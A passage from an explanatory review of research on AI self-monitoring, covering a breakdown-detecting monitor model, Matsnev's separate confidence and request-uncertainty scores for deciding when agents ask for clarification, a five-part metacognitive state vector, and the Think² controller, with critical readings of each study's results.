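On English chats, training raised the monitor's accuracy from 73.2% to 81.5%, close to the 82.7% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved without examples. On Japanese chats, accuracy rose only from 65.0% to 67.9%, even though the training data included Japanese.

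The third test used records of customer-service calls, with codes in place of the speakers' words. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 67.2%, which Ghassel and colleagues present as evidence that the skill transfers. But only about a third of the calls broke down, so a monitor that never reported a breakdown would also have scored about 67%. The trained monitor did, however, detect roughly 70% of the breakdowns. The untrained model scored higher than the trained one, at 71.6%, when its prompt included four examples.

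The monitor takes less than half a second per turn on a single graphics processor, so the system's cost depends mainly on how often the monitor calls the larger model. Ghassel and colleagues estimate that the system costs 54% less than using Llama 3.1 405B for every reply, assuming that 10% of turns go to the larger model. In the English test, however, the monitor sent about 70% of turns to the larger model to catch 88% of the breakdowns.

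At the paper's prices, the ordinary assistant, a 70-billion-parameter model, costs 30% as much as the larger model. If 70% of turns also went to the larger model, the system would cost more than using that model for everything. The test conversations came from older chatbots, and the reported scores imply that about two thirds of their replies were breakdowns. Current assistants fail far less often, so sending only 10% of turns to the larger model may be realistic, but establishing the saving would require a test on real conversations.

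The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite the replies in 100 breakdowns that the monitor had correctly detected, using the monitor's explanations. Another language model judged that 97 of the rewrites solved the problem. The test left out the breakdowns that the monitor missed and the good replies that it flagged by mistake. It also didn't include a comparison in which Sonnet rewrote the replies unaided, so it's unclear how much the explanations helped.

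The training data is a bigger limitation when a model misreads documents. The monitor learned from casual chats to spot replies that don't fit the conversation, and "At nine" fits a question about opening hours even if it misreads the notice. To catch that mistake, a monitor would need to be trained to check replies against documents. It would also have to read the notice correctly, which an 8-billion-parameter model may fail to do if the text is long or difficult.

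### Separating an unclear request from a difficult task

An agent may have low confidence because the task is difficult or because the request is unclear, but only an unclear request is a good reason to ask the user for details. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents write separate scores at every step for their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score ranged from 0 for a complete request to 1 for one missing critical details, and agents had to ask for clarification when it was 0.5 or higher.

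The agent writes both scores itself rather than relying on an outside monitor, although a fixed rule acts on the second score. The agent can use everything in its context, including its earlier scores. The method needs no training, extra model or access to hidden states, so it works with commercial models that developers can access only through an online service.

Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1, on shopping and household tasks. Half the requests lacked a detail, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. Using two scores instead of a single confidence score raised the average F1 for asking at the right times from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks.

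These gains look less impressive given that half the requests were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have an F1 of 0.67. Accuracy is a fairer measure, because always asking would be right only half the time. The agents with two scores averaged 68% accuracy on household tasks, so they could often tell complete requests from incomplete ones, but 49% on shopping tasks, no better than chance. GPT-OSS 120B was right on only 21% of the shopping tasks and asked mostly about requests that were already complete. Perhaps it asked for help when it couldn't find a product that matched a detailed description.

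The extra scores may also have made the agents worse at their tasks. Across all the benchmarks and models, the average success rate was 28.6% with a single confidence score and 27.0% with two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop in GPT-5.1's success rate on tasks that used simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%, is harder to attribute to chance. Matsnev read the failed attempts and found that the agents had often argued at length about whether the request was complete and then given little thought to the action.

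The confidence scores were much too high to use as probabilities. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, and its confidence exceeded its success rate on every benchmark. The scores were better at ranking attempts, though counting the steps in each attempt sometimes worked just as well:

| AUROC for predicting success, GPT-5.1 | Shopping | Household | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, combined over all steps | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
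| Number of steps, fewer being better | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

On household tasks, failed attempts took more steps than successful ones, and step count alone distinguished the two almost perfectly. Confidence was clearly more informative than step count only on the websites.

The experiment also made asking for clarification easier than it is in practice. When an agent asked about an incomplete request, the software revealed the full request no matter what the question was. A real user would answer only the question asked, and models prompted by a probe often asked the wrong question.

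Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to distinguish unclear requests from difficult tasks, because with prompting the agent has to divide its reasoning between the task and the scores. He points to SAGE-Agent, a system in which training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%.

### A five-part state vector

Sethi, who called current systems "fundamentally unaware", has proposed a broader monitor with colleagues. Its "metacognitive state vector" contains five numbers, which Fast Company Middle East lists:

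- emotional awareness, for emotionally charged content
- correctness evaluation, for confidence in the answer
- experience matching, for resemblance to earlier situations
- conflict detection, for contradictory information
- problem importance, for stakes and urgency

The vector controls a group of language models. If it indicates a problem, such as low confidence or conflicting information, the group switches from quick answers to slower reasoning. The system would need extra computation to assess every request, and more whenever it used the slower reasoning.

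The articles describe how the vector should work but give no measurements of whether it improves answers. According to DT Next's *Artificial Metacognition*, its five numbers come from the models' qualitative self-assessments. The system would therefore have the same weaknesses as those assessments. If a model missed the footnote with the Saturday hours, it might report high confidence, a familiar situation, no conflict and low stakes, and the group would keep its quick answer. Irrelevant text that raised the model's confidence could have the same effect.

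Conflict detection is the most promising part for reading documents, because a contradiction between two passages is a specific thing to look for. But the system would have to search for contradictions on every request, even those that seem easy.

*Think²* (2026) includes a simpler switch of this kind. Its controller decides whether each query needs a direct answer or a longer process of finding and correcting errors. The same base model makes this decision and answers the query. But the controller chooses before there is an answer to check. A question about Saturday opening hours looks easy, so it would probably get a direct answer even if the notice was confusing.
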